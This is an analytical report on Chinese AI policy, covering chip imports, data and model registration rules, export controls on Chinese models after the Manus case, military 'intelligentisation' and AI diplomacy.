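A government that expected AGI within a few years would have wanted every H200 it could get. If the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is right, Beijing left chips in storage that could have provided more than seven times the computing power of Horinger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. Washington had licensed far fewer, but Beijing did not use even the licences it had.

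Beijing made an exception for training and let the best laboratories rent newer Nvidia chips abroad, so until November 2026 its ban on most imports did less harm to frontier research than to ordinary cloud customers. The exception is evidence that officials value frontier models, as supporters of the AGI view can argue. But it was a small concession for a government racing to build AGI, since it covered fewer than 200,000 chips, divided among several companies, and came more than a year after Beijing began discouraging the H20.

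The limits fit the control view better, but fear of a cut-off alone does not explain them. A country with only that fear would stockpile foreign chips while it could, as Chinese companies did with foreign HBM. For finished chips, Beijing accepted the arrangement most exposed to a cut-off, in which its companies used Nvidia hardware in other countries and could lose access if American rules changed.

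The difference makes sense if Beijing's aim was to protect its chipmakers. Imported memory goes into Huawei's chips, whereas imported H200s take customers away from Huawei. Those customers bring in revenue, and Epoch AI thinks that laboratories forced to use Ascend chips will also find faults in the software and help Huawei fix them. According to Geopolitechs, once developers have built their systems on Chinese software, Nvidia might be shut out of the market even if Washington dropped its export controls.

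Chinese memory production will not be large until near the end of the decade, so Beijing is giving up compute in 2026 for a stronger chip industry around 2030. That would be very risky if its leaders expected AGI by 2028, but less so if they thought it was much further off.

The applications view does not easily explain China's treatment of the H20. The chip was well suited to running models for hospitals, banks and factories, which is what AI+ needs, yet officials discouraged companies from buying it. Higher prices for H200 servers also make AI more expensive to use. The damage is smaller than it would have been in 2024, because Huawei's newer chips can do much of this work at a tolerable cost. Beijing appears to favour using some foreign chips for training and Chinese chips for inference, which concentrates self-reliance in the work where Chinese chips are least inferior.

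The policy may be less planned than it looks. Beijing was negotiating with Washington over trade throughout this period, and a refusal to buy could have been a bargaining tactic. The mixture of bans, permits and exceptions could also be a compromise between companies that wanted Nvidia's chips and ministries that wanted to protect Huawei.

The American rule should make Beijing's priorities easier to judge. As long as Chinese laboratories could rent the compute they needed in Indonesia or Malaysia, officials could limit chip imports without choosing between frontier training and domestic supply. By mid-February 2027, much of that rented compute may be gone. If Beijing then releases the H200s in Hong Kong to its leading laboratories, it will be putting frontier training ahead of protecting Huawei. If it leaves them there while Moonshot's next model is delayed by six months, it will be very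 hard to argue that China is racing to build AGI soon.

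## Data and model rules inside China

Chinese officials see data as an economic resource that the country could use much better, and as a security risk once it goes abroad. Rules for AI models came later and deal mainly with the content chatbots generate for the public.

### Data as a factor of production

In 2019 the Party's Central Committee added data to its list of factors of production, the inputs an economy needs to make anything, traditionally land, labour and capital. In 2020 it told officials to build a market for data. Ownership of data is hard to define because any number of companies can use the same dataset at once, and a buyer who has seen it can easily copy it. In December 2022 the leadership avoided this problem by creating separate rights to hold data, to process it and to sell products made from it. A hospital could keep its scans, for example, while a company trained a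 diagnostic model on them.

The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023 under the planning ministry, is in charge of building this market. Its first large campaign promoted the use of data in 12 fields, including farming, manufacturing and healthcare. The agency often works with more powerful ones. In July 2026, it issued guidance on basic internet resources with two ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, according to 中新经纬's *四部门：开展人工智能等技术与互联网基础资源融合创新技术攻关* (2026).

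The 2026 five-year plan gives data a larger role in AI. In the DigiChina forum, Triolo points to the plan's provisions for national collections of training text, high-quality datasets for particular industries and a framework for the reasonable use of training data. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says a national data market is an old ambition that matters more now because it could supply data for technical uses of AI. Factory and hospital records would help AI+ more directly than AGI research.

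### Sending data abroad

Three laws, passed between 2016 and 2021, restrict the transfer of data out of China. The Cyberspace Administration relaxed the detailed requirements in March 2024 after foreign companies complained. The main thresholds are now based on the number of people whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| What the company sends | What it needs |
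|---|---|
| "Important data", which officials define sector by sector | Government security assessment |
| Personal data on more than 1 million people, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | Government security assessment |
| Personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract or a certificate |
| Personal data on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of these |

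Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, need an assessment even for smaller amounts of personal data. There are exceptions for routine needs such as booking a hotel abroad.

These rules affect where Chinese companies can train models. A laboratory that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia can easily train on public web pages there, but it would usually need approval to send a large Chinese hospital's patient records there. The data rules therefore create demand for computing inside China, especially for applied AI, even when foreign chips are better.

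### The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus

In September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the Cyber Security Association of China and the national internet emergency centre released version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, a collection of text for training models. It contains 120 gigabytes of what the organisers call trusted data. According to ITHome's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026), the contributors included Baidu, iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and developers must register and verify their identity to get the data. NetEase's *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026) reported that the organisers released two smaller collections with it, one for cybersecurity and one for detecting AI-generated material.

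David Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, sees the corpus as a way both to make models better at Chinese and to keep politically suspect material out of their training. The organisers mention only quality and trustworthiness, but a body that also runs China's censorship would probably not separate these from politics.

The corpus is too small to have much effect on a frontier model's politics. If it is all Chinese text, it holds about 40 billion characters. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even at one token per character, the corpus would have made up less than 0.3% of that data. It could help a small company that wants text unlikely to cause trouble with regulators, but a large laboratory still has to collect most of its data elsewhere.

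### What a company must do before launch

The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued China's rules for generative AI in July 2023, effective that August. A company that wants to offer a general-purpose chatbot goes through roughly five steps.

1. It works out whether the rules apply. They cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt research, and tools that a company builds for its own staff.
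2. It checks its training data. The data must come from lawful sources, and the company has to reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
3. It tests the model, or pays an outside assessor to do so, and writes a security assessment.
4. It submits the assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions to the provincial cyberspace office. Officials there try out the model and pass the application to the national Cyberspace Administration. The company also registers its algorithm separately.
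5. Once it has approval, it launches the service and displays the registration number.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in 2024, which became the basis of a national standard the next year. The committee listed 31 risks. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and the others include discrimination, stolen trade secrets and violations of privacy.

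| What the company tests | Pass mark in the 2024 document |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 pieces of training data, checked by people | 96% acceptable |
| At least 10% of the training data, checked by software | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 questions covering the 31 risks | 90% acceptable |
| At least 300 questions that the model should refuse | 95% refused |
| At least 300 questions that the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

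The questions in the last test have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. The model has to give answers that officials find acceptable. The 90% pass mark leaves room for some failures because no developer can control every answer, which is why companies also need keyword filters.

A company's duties continue after launch. It must label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. According to Zou Xuegeng (邹学庚, 2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, the Supreme People's Court said in September 2026 that a provider is liable if its model violates someone's privacy or reputation and the provider fails to act promptly after a complaint. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan.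 The law also provides for state support for AI research, training data and compute. Zou, a law professor, describes the law as an attempt to balance development and security.

### How many models, and how long it takes

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national registration. Local offices had used a simpler procedure to register another 435 applications built on already approved models. These figures are plausible but warrant some caution, because they come from a ChatGPT answer that Cowhig (2026) published in *Preventing AI Doomsday?*. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 national registrations at the end of 2024. If both national totals are right, it approved an average of more than one service a day in 2025.

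The 2023 rules set no deadline for a decision. Chinese lawyers and filing agents commonly tell clients to allow three to six months. Baidu waited about five and a half months to release ERNIE in 2023, but the rules came into force only 16 days before the wait ended, so most of the delay came from the lack of a procedure.

### Chen Yixin's warning

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service as minister of state security, published an article on AI in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reported that he called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. He also listed six risks, which appear in Chinese in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

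Chen put politics first. He wrote that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026, and that the country's models processed over 140 trillion tokens a day. He said hostile forces were using deepfakes, AI-written articles and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) translates his conclusion as "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security".

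The second risk he listed was cyberattack. He cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The third was espionage and leaks. He wrote that some Chinese users send sensitive information abroad by entering it into foreign AI products. He also wrote that an open-source agent nicknamed "Lobster", popular in early 2026, could let outsiders take control of people's devices. The other three risks were foreign technology restrictions, the strain on law and public administration, and AI in war.

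Chen's remedies would strengthen his own ministry and its partners. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he asked for tougher security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and faster legislation. A security minister has reason to emphasise threats, so the article is better evidence of what his ministry wants than of how the whole leadership ranks its aims. But he also repeated the official policy of self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach", as Cowhig translates it in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). None of the six risks he lists concerns machines that match human ability.

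### The case for models governed at home

Many people now ask a chatbot about history, law or the news instead of searching for a web page. If the chatbot is foreign, the Party has no say in its answers, because the company that runs it doesn't register with the Cyberspace Administration and Chinese officials cannot make it retrain the model. On this argument, China needs general-purpose models that Chinese companies train and the Party supervises, whether or not they ever lead to AGI.

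China's older censorship methods would not work well on chatbots. Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, wrote that officials removed 828 million items and penalised 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025, according to *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026). That is about 450,000 items a day. Censors can delete a post after it appears, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, usually in private, so it is easier to shape the model before launch.

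Chen's article supports this argument less directly than it might seem. His political warning is about people who use AI to produce propaganda, and he criticises foreign AI products for leaking data rather than for what they tell Chinese citizens. Yang Xiaotong (杨晓彤, 2025), a philosopher at Zhejiang University, supports it much more directly in *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对*. Yang argues that training data, model design and even the user interface can carry a foreign culture's values and weaken people's identification with mainstream ones. *A Reshaped World?*, by scholars at Huaqiao University, also connects leadership in AI with control of information. Both are academic works and do not bind officials.

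The registration rules are firmer evidence. Under the 2024 standards document, companies that built on another firm's model were to use an approved one, which in practice excluded American models. In 2025 Apple, which used ChatGPT elsewhere, chose Alibaba as a partner for AI on its iPhones in China. Beijing gives up little through this restriction, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

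The argument is stronger for governing models in China than for training them there. Developers can change a finished model's political answers fairly cheaply. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions that Chinese models avoid. A Chinese company could retrain an American open-weight model to avoid those questions and submit it for testing. Officials might still worry about biases that their tests had missed, but a few thousand questions would not catch every bias in a Chinese model either.

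### Control of speech, with or without AGI

Registration slows Chinese developers, but the rules exempt research. DeepSeek can train a model of any size without registering it and needs approval only to offer it to the Chinese public. A delay of a few months would lose it customers and revenue but need not stop its next training run. The slowdown is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the view of ChinaTalk's sceptic that Beijing was not racing to AGI. Registration burdens small companies more, because they have fewer users over whom to spread the cost of testing.

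The government has also made the rules easier to comply with. An April 2023 draft would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee. The final version, three months later, called for companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. In the DigiChina forum, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes China's treatment of generative AI as permissive. She argues that regulators let companies experiment, then intervene once a risk becomes obvious, though sudden interventions can frighten investors.

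The rules are little evidence of whether the state believes in AGI, because they apply regardless of how capable a model is. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute. China's registration rules have no such threshold, so a simple tourism chatbot faces the same tests as a frontier model. Hundreds of services are registered, and most must be far from the frontier. The state would want these tests even if it were certain that AI would never get much better, because today's chatbots can give answers that the Party dislikes.

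These rules fit the control view better, though they concern speech rather than supply. A Chinese company that trained its model entirely on Huawei chips would still have to register it. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (*Le Grand Continent*, 2026) concludes that the Party worries most about AI's effect on its grip on politics. On 1 December, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (*People's Daily*, 2026) called being "safe and controllable" an increasingly important condition for AI's development. That phrase is broad enough to cover suppliers, speech and the behaviour of machines.

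Officials have begun to address what more capable systems might do. The day after Chen's article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its AI governance framework, which focuses on agents and robots. Martin reports that it identifies "loss of control" as a core risk but is guidance rather than law. Officials could have this concern without believing in AGI, since an agent with access to a company's accounts could do serious damage even if it were less capable than a person.

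## Export controls on Chinese models, companies and investment

The Chinese government uses registration to control which AI models reach the country's public. In 2026 it also began to control which AI technology and companies could leave the country. The first case involved a start-up that had already left China.

### The Manus case

Chinese founders launched the AI agent Manus in spring 2025. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong Zhihui 荣智慧, 2026) reports that the company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products. Less than two weeks later, several Chinese ministries opened an investigation. In April 2026 the planning ministry's office for security reviews of foreign investment banned the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus said in August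 that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

Beijing had thus undone a sale between a company based in Singapore and a buyer in California. Chinese critics thought Beijing was entitled to do this because engineers had developed the technology in China and the Singapore company was only a shell for selling it. A research institute at Fudan University called this arrangement 洗澡式出海, roughly "taking a bath before going abroad", because the company was trying to wash off its Chinese origins.

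We can learn little about general AI from the case. Manus had not trained a frontier model of its own, and its agent relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Meta was buying a popular product and the team behind it. Beijing's order is better evidence that it did not want successful start-ups to escape its authority by moving abroad. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had relocated overseas had broken export-control law, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

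### New rules and private talks in July

The government had stopped the Manus sale after Meta announced it. State Council rules on overseas investment that took effect on 1 July 2026 gave officials clearer powers to act in such cases. Tan writes that officials can unwind completed deals, block unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology and examine investments that might harm China's strategic interests. The government also set up a channel for reporting suspected attempts to evade export controls, for example by sending technology through a third country.

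Six days later, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). Officials from the planning ministry also attended. According to unnamed people quoted by The Straits Times, the talks covered both open-weight and closed models, including unreleased ones. Officials raised the possibility of treating theft or leaks of AI technology as a national security offence, and of restricting who could fund AI start-ups. They had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models.

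OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a broader consultation that included chipmakers. The stated concern was how to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and "star start-ups", but the consultation also covered transfers of important training data. Some in the industry warned regulators against tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

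At the Shanghai conference in the same month, laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Both accounts could be true, since officials can ask companies about a possible rule without telling them to do anything. Executives also had little reason to tell foreign visitors about confidential talks.

### What the October proposal covers

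On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The table shows the main AI entries, as Rong and the commerce ministry describe them.

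| Technology | Exports the ministries would ban | Exports that would need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models that meet any one of three tests of size or ability |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that can, for example, split a job into at least 20 steps or coordinate at least 60 agents, with set success rates |
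| Hacking tools | AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it | AI that helps people find software flaws |
| Chips | None | Designs for advanced AI and memory chips |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for linking and running 10,000 or more AI chips |

"Core data" is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law and concerns national security and the foundations of the economy. The ban would cover even a small model trained on core data, while a much larger model trained on public web pages would at most need a licence.

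The three tests for large models are 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations in training, 2 trillion or more parameters, and a place among the world's ten most capable models. Many models are likely to reach the parameter threshold before the training threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the training threshold. A hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, using 60 billion for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, would meet the parameter threshold with only about a tenth of the operations needed to meet the training threshold.

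Rong names three models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong thinks it qualifies because it ranks in the top ten. The top-ten test is the hardest to apply, because rankings disagree and a model can drop out when a competitor releases a better one. Companies now want clearer guidance on how to follow the new policy as a whole, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

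### One model, from online service to foreign server

The commerce ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. In its *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry applied this test to the ways Chinese companies sell AI abroad. When a foreign customer uses a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, the company's server receives the request and returns an answer. The model's parameters do not move, so the company has exported a service and needs no licence. The ministry treats websites, apps and online software subscriptions the same way.

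Suppose a company in Hangzhou has a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters, trained without sensitive data, and a bank in Malaysia wants to use it. The company's obligations would depend on how it supplied the model.

| What the company does | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Answers the bank's questions from servers in China | No technology export licence |
| Copies the model to its own servers in Malaysia | A licence, which officials may grant automatically |
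| Installs the model on the bank's servers | A licence, which officials could refuse |
| Publishes the parameters for anyone to download | An automatic licence |
| Sells the model, or control of the company that owns it, to a foreign buyer | A licence, and possibly an investment review |

The bank might prefer its own copy to keep customers' records in the building. But that arrangement gives Beijing the least control, since the Hangzhou company could not take the model back or easily find out who else had copied it. If the company ran the model on its own servers, it could still restrict access.

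If the company published the parameters, the bank could download them without asking anyone. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the ministries would exclude from the controls models already released openly and technology already published in academic papers, and would grant automatic licences for future open releases. A company would therefore face more scrutiny for supplying one private copy of a model to a Malaysian bank than for publishing it for anyone to download, including Meta and the Pentagon.

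This makes more sense if the aim is to stop foreign companies from obtaining something their competitors cannot get than if it is to keep powerful models from foreigners. An open release gives everyone the finished model, while an acquisition like Meta's gives one company the engineers, the training methods and the next model as well.

Another weakness of the exemption for online services is that foreign developers could use a Chinese model's answers to train their own models, as American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing with theirs. The commerce ministry also exempts small versions that run on a customer's own device, such as a phone, even though their parameters leave China. Officials presumably decided that models this small were not worth protecting.

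### Registration and the final rules

The consultation ran until 15 November, but one requirement took effect on the day of the proposal. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the listed technologies. It must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. Exports include selling a technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of its owner to a foreign company, as the Manus sale would have done.

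On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that, within six days of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone on to release technology openly and license it abroad. The account was answering rumours that China was stopping AI exports, so it had reason to pick cases that went smoothly. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open a new market to the company.

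A better test came on 4 November, when Moonshot openly released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model well above the proposed parameter limit, and Beijing did not stop it. But registration gives officials only information, not a formal power of refusal, so the release is limited evidence of what they will do once they can withhold a licence.

The terms described here come from the October draft, which the ministries may change. The catalogue's previous revision took more than six months, from a draft in January 2025 to a final text that July. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the October draft told Yuyuan Tantian that some of the AI thresholds had already changed during the preceding months to keep up with the industry.

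### Mythos and the official reasons

The commerce ministry gave safety as its main reason. It argued that AI able to write malicious code could be used to attack power grids, defence systems or government networks, and would be especially dangerous in the hands of groups that no state controls. It also wanted to keep AI under human control. The ministry said the revision was routine and did not target any country.

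Anthropic's Claude Mythos made these worries concrete. In April 2026 the company restricted the model to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Chinese officials feared it could be used against China, as did Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, who argued that China needed a comparable model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were trying to develop such models.

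If a Chinese laboratory built and published a model similar to one that Anthropic runs in the United States, anyone could use it against Chinese networks, and nobody could recall it. Chinese export controls could address that risk, though they cannot protect China from Anthropic's own model. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the problem as a conflict between Beijing's policy of spreading open models and its growing concern about what they can do.

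The October proposal does little to resolve that conflict. The ministries would ban exports of specialised tools for writing malicious code, but a general model that programs well can also find flaws in other people's programs, and its developer could publish it under an automatic licence. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts proposed stricter rules. Companies would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, but the state would review more advanced ones and keep the most sensitive frontier models off the public internet or inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of their discussion. The commerce ministry had also discussed limits on open models with companies before the July report, but its October draft made open releases easier than private sales.

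Chinese commentators explain the controls more in terms of competition. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that the catalogue could prevent other countries from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. He complained that some of these countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over what it has developed. Rong describes the change as a new stage in which China puts "technological sovereignty" first.

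### Why Beijing still wants to give models away

Open-weight models became important in China before they became a diplomatic tool. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces their importance to late 2022, when the American chip controls and ChatGPT came within two months of each other. Open-weight models quickly became central to Chinese companies' efforts to catch up. A company short of chips can also reach foreign users by giving its model away, because those users run it on their own hardware.

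By July 2026 the practice had become state policy. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi again promoted open-source AI, and the government published a plan to spread Chinese open-source models abroad and set up international cooperation centres. Twenty-nine countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which has its headquarters in Shanghai and focuses on developing countries. The October draft supports this policy, since the ministries promised to ease technology exports for cooperation among the organisation's members.

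Tan points out that wider use of Chinese models could also make money for China by creating customers for its chips, cloud services and computing equipment. China's semiconductor exports were already 122% higher by value in June 2026 than a year earlier, and its computing equipment exports were 53% higher. This growth probably comes more from the worldwide building of data centres than from Chinese models, but it shows the size of the market.

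The policy fits the applications view well. It is harder to reconcile with a race to AGI, because an open release lets American laboratories study China's best work. Chinese leaders may think the risk is small while the Americans are ahead. A laboratory in second place gives away less by publishing than the leader would, and gains users it could not otherwise reach.

### A strategic asset, an American model or a bargaining chip

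Two of the tests in the October draft, the 10²⁶ operations and the place in the top ten, concern a model's likely capability, regardless of the buyer. This is some evidence that Beijing regards strong general models as a national asset, since a list of buyers would have been more useful to a government that cared only about leverage over particular countries. However, the ministry's explanation does not mention general AI (通用人工智能), and the same proposal covers the manufacture of solar cells. Chinese companies are at or near the front of both industries, and the state may simply be protecting technology that foreigners would like to buy.

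Part of the Chinese draft resembles a rule that Washington published in January 2025, which would have required licences to export closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations but exempted open-weight ones. Washington abandoned the rule that May, days before companies had to comply. The Chinese draft uses the same threshold and treats open models almost as generously. Yuyuan Tantian stresses the contrast instead, since the American rule sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them, while China claims to apply objective technical standards to everyone. The promise of easier exports for members of the Shanghai organisation weakens that claim, because no major Western democracy was among its founding members.

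Beijing may not have been responding to Washington's June order against Anthropic's newest models. Chinese officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, so they may have started before the order. Revising the catalogue was not a new method either, as Beijing has done so repeatedly since 2001. In August 2020, weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added technology for personalised recommendations. ByteDance then needed Chinese permission to sell TikTok with its recommendation algorithm.

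The TikTok case is the best precedent for viewing the controls as a bargaining tool. Rong also writes that the new list gives China bargaining "chips" for international negotiations over AI. But their value depends on how much the other side wants the technology. In 2020 the bidders for TikTok wanted an algorithm that only ByteDance had. American laboratories in 2026 have better models than their Chinese competitors and can download most of the Chinese models, so a refusal to license Kimi to them would do them little harm. Beijing has more leverage over start-ups that American companies want to buy, as it showed with Manus, and over developing countries that hope to run Chinese models on their own servers.

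Yuyuan Tantian also described the management of technology trade as a "state capability" (国家能力) that China should build, meaning the government's skill in finding and stopping harmful transfers and in shaping international rules. This is close to the control view, and Beijing could want such a capability whatever it believed about AGI. The automatic licence is useful for this kind of control too. It places almost no burden on companies today, but it would give officials notice of each large open release, and they could make approval harder if a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

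## Military competition and international rules for advanced AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were planning for AI years before the Politburo first mentioned general AI in 2023. At the 2017 Party congress, Xi told them to speed up military "intelligentisation" (智能化). A 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

### "Intelligentised" warfare

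Chinese doctrine describes three stages of modern war. Mechanised forces depend on engines and armour. Informatised forces add sensors and networks, so that a ship can fire at a target that only an aircraft can see. In an intelligentised force, AI handles many of the steps between seeing a target and firing at it. Software picks out a likely missile launcher from drone video, checks it against other reports and suggests which unit should attack, and a commander accepts or rejects the suggestion. The side that does this faster can fire first. AI may also let drones keep working after the enemy jams their radio links.

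The 2026 five-year plan continues this work. In *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Nishanth P reports that the plan emphasises AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, information networks and emerging technologies. An army can buy all of these without general AI. Recognising a launcher in a video, for example, is a narrow task, for which a small model that fits inside a drone may be more useful than a large one that needs a data centre.

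The PLA has experimented with general-purpose models too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama 2 to answer military questions. They hoped their version, ChatBIT, would help with intelligence analysis and operational decisions. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed a self-driving military support vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Later that year Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours.

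These accounts come mostly from people with a product to sell or research to publish, so they are better evidence of the PLA's interest than of what its units use. ChatBIT's developers were evidently willing to start from an American model.

In public, the PLA mostly asks for specific systems. The tenders that Reuters described were for things like robot dogs that scout in packs. Some officers have written about how general AI might change war, but they seem to treat it as a prospect to prepare for rather than something to order. CSET found in 2024 that Chinese defence experts were worried about more basic problems, such as poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust AI's advice. A more general model would not solve all of these. The PLA has little combat data of its own because it has not fought a major war since 1979. It also answers first to the Party, and its commanders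 have reason to distrust a machine that chooses its own goals.

China's position on autonomous weapons places few limits on the PLA. In 2018 Chinese diplomats proposed a very narrow definition of the weapons that states might ban. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, act without any human control, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on these terms would allow almost everything the PLA is likely to buy. In 2024 China declined to endorse a document on responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

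A secret military programme for general AI is possible, but the public evidence supports the applications view better.

### Each country's right to set its own rules

In diplomacy, China uses "sovereignty" over AI to mean that each government may set its own rules. Xi made the same claim for the internet in 2015, and the principle protects the Party's control of chatbots at home. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked companies that sell AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the buyer's country. It also opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies, a complaint aimed mainly at the United States and its chip controls.

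China wants the United Nations to lead on common rules for AI. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and the United States has no veto there. In 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 it decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but neither can inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. A leading role for the UN therefore gives China influence over the wording of AI rules while barely limiting its own freedom to develop the technology.

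The Trump administration also defends its sovereignty over AI, but against the UN as much as anyone. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Washington has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. A binding limit on superintelligence would probably require foreign inspectors in both countries' laboratories, which both governments' ideas of sovereignty make hard to accept.

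### Xi's speech in Shanghai and the new organisation

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with four questions. The first was how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think, according to *人工智能向何处去？习近平强调八个字* (China News Service, 2026). The others concerned safety, ethics and unequal access. He then made four points, on openness and innovation, safety, respect for different civilisations, and global governance.

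On safety, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the translation from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In April 2025 he had told the Politburo to build nearly the same system, with the aim of making AI safe, reliable and controllable. Unlike "controllable", "under human control" can only really refer to the machine. He also said that measures against loss of control must keep up as AI advances faster. ChinaTalk concludes that Xi has raised technical AI safety "to the highest policy agenda". That may be too strong, since safety was one of four points and innovation came first. A commentary on the Party journal *Qiushi*'s website repeated Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and added that stability without speed is stagnation.

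Xi made familiar complaints about other countries, objecting to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above another's. Three months later, China's commerce ministry used security arguments to justify its proposed export controls on Chinese AI.

The World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries founded that month, is the main institution China has built for this diplomacy. Xinhua calls it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and says its purpose is to help developing countries speed up their work on AI and improve their ability to innovate, use the technology and govern it. That is the work of a development agency, and Xinhua mentions no power to bind members, inspect laboratories or limit training.

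Members may also get Chinese technology more easily under the October draft on export controls. But a country that builds its national AI on Chinese chips and cloud services would depend on licences from Beijing, much as Singapore depends on licences from Washington.

### Talks with Washington

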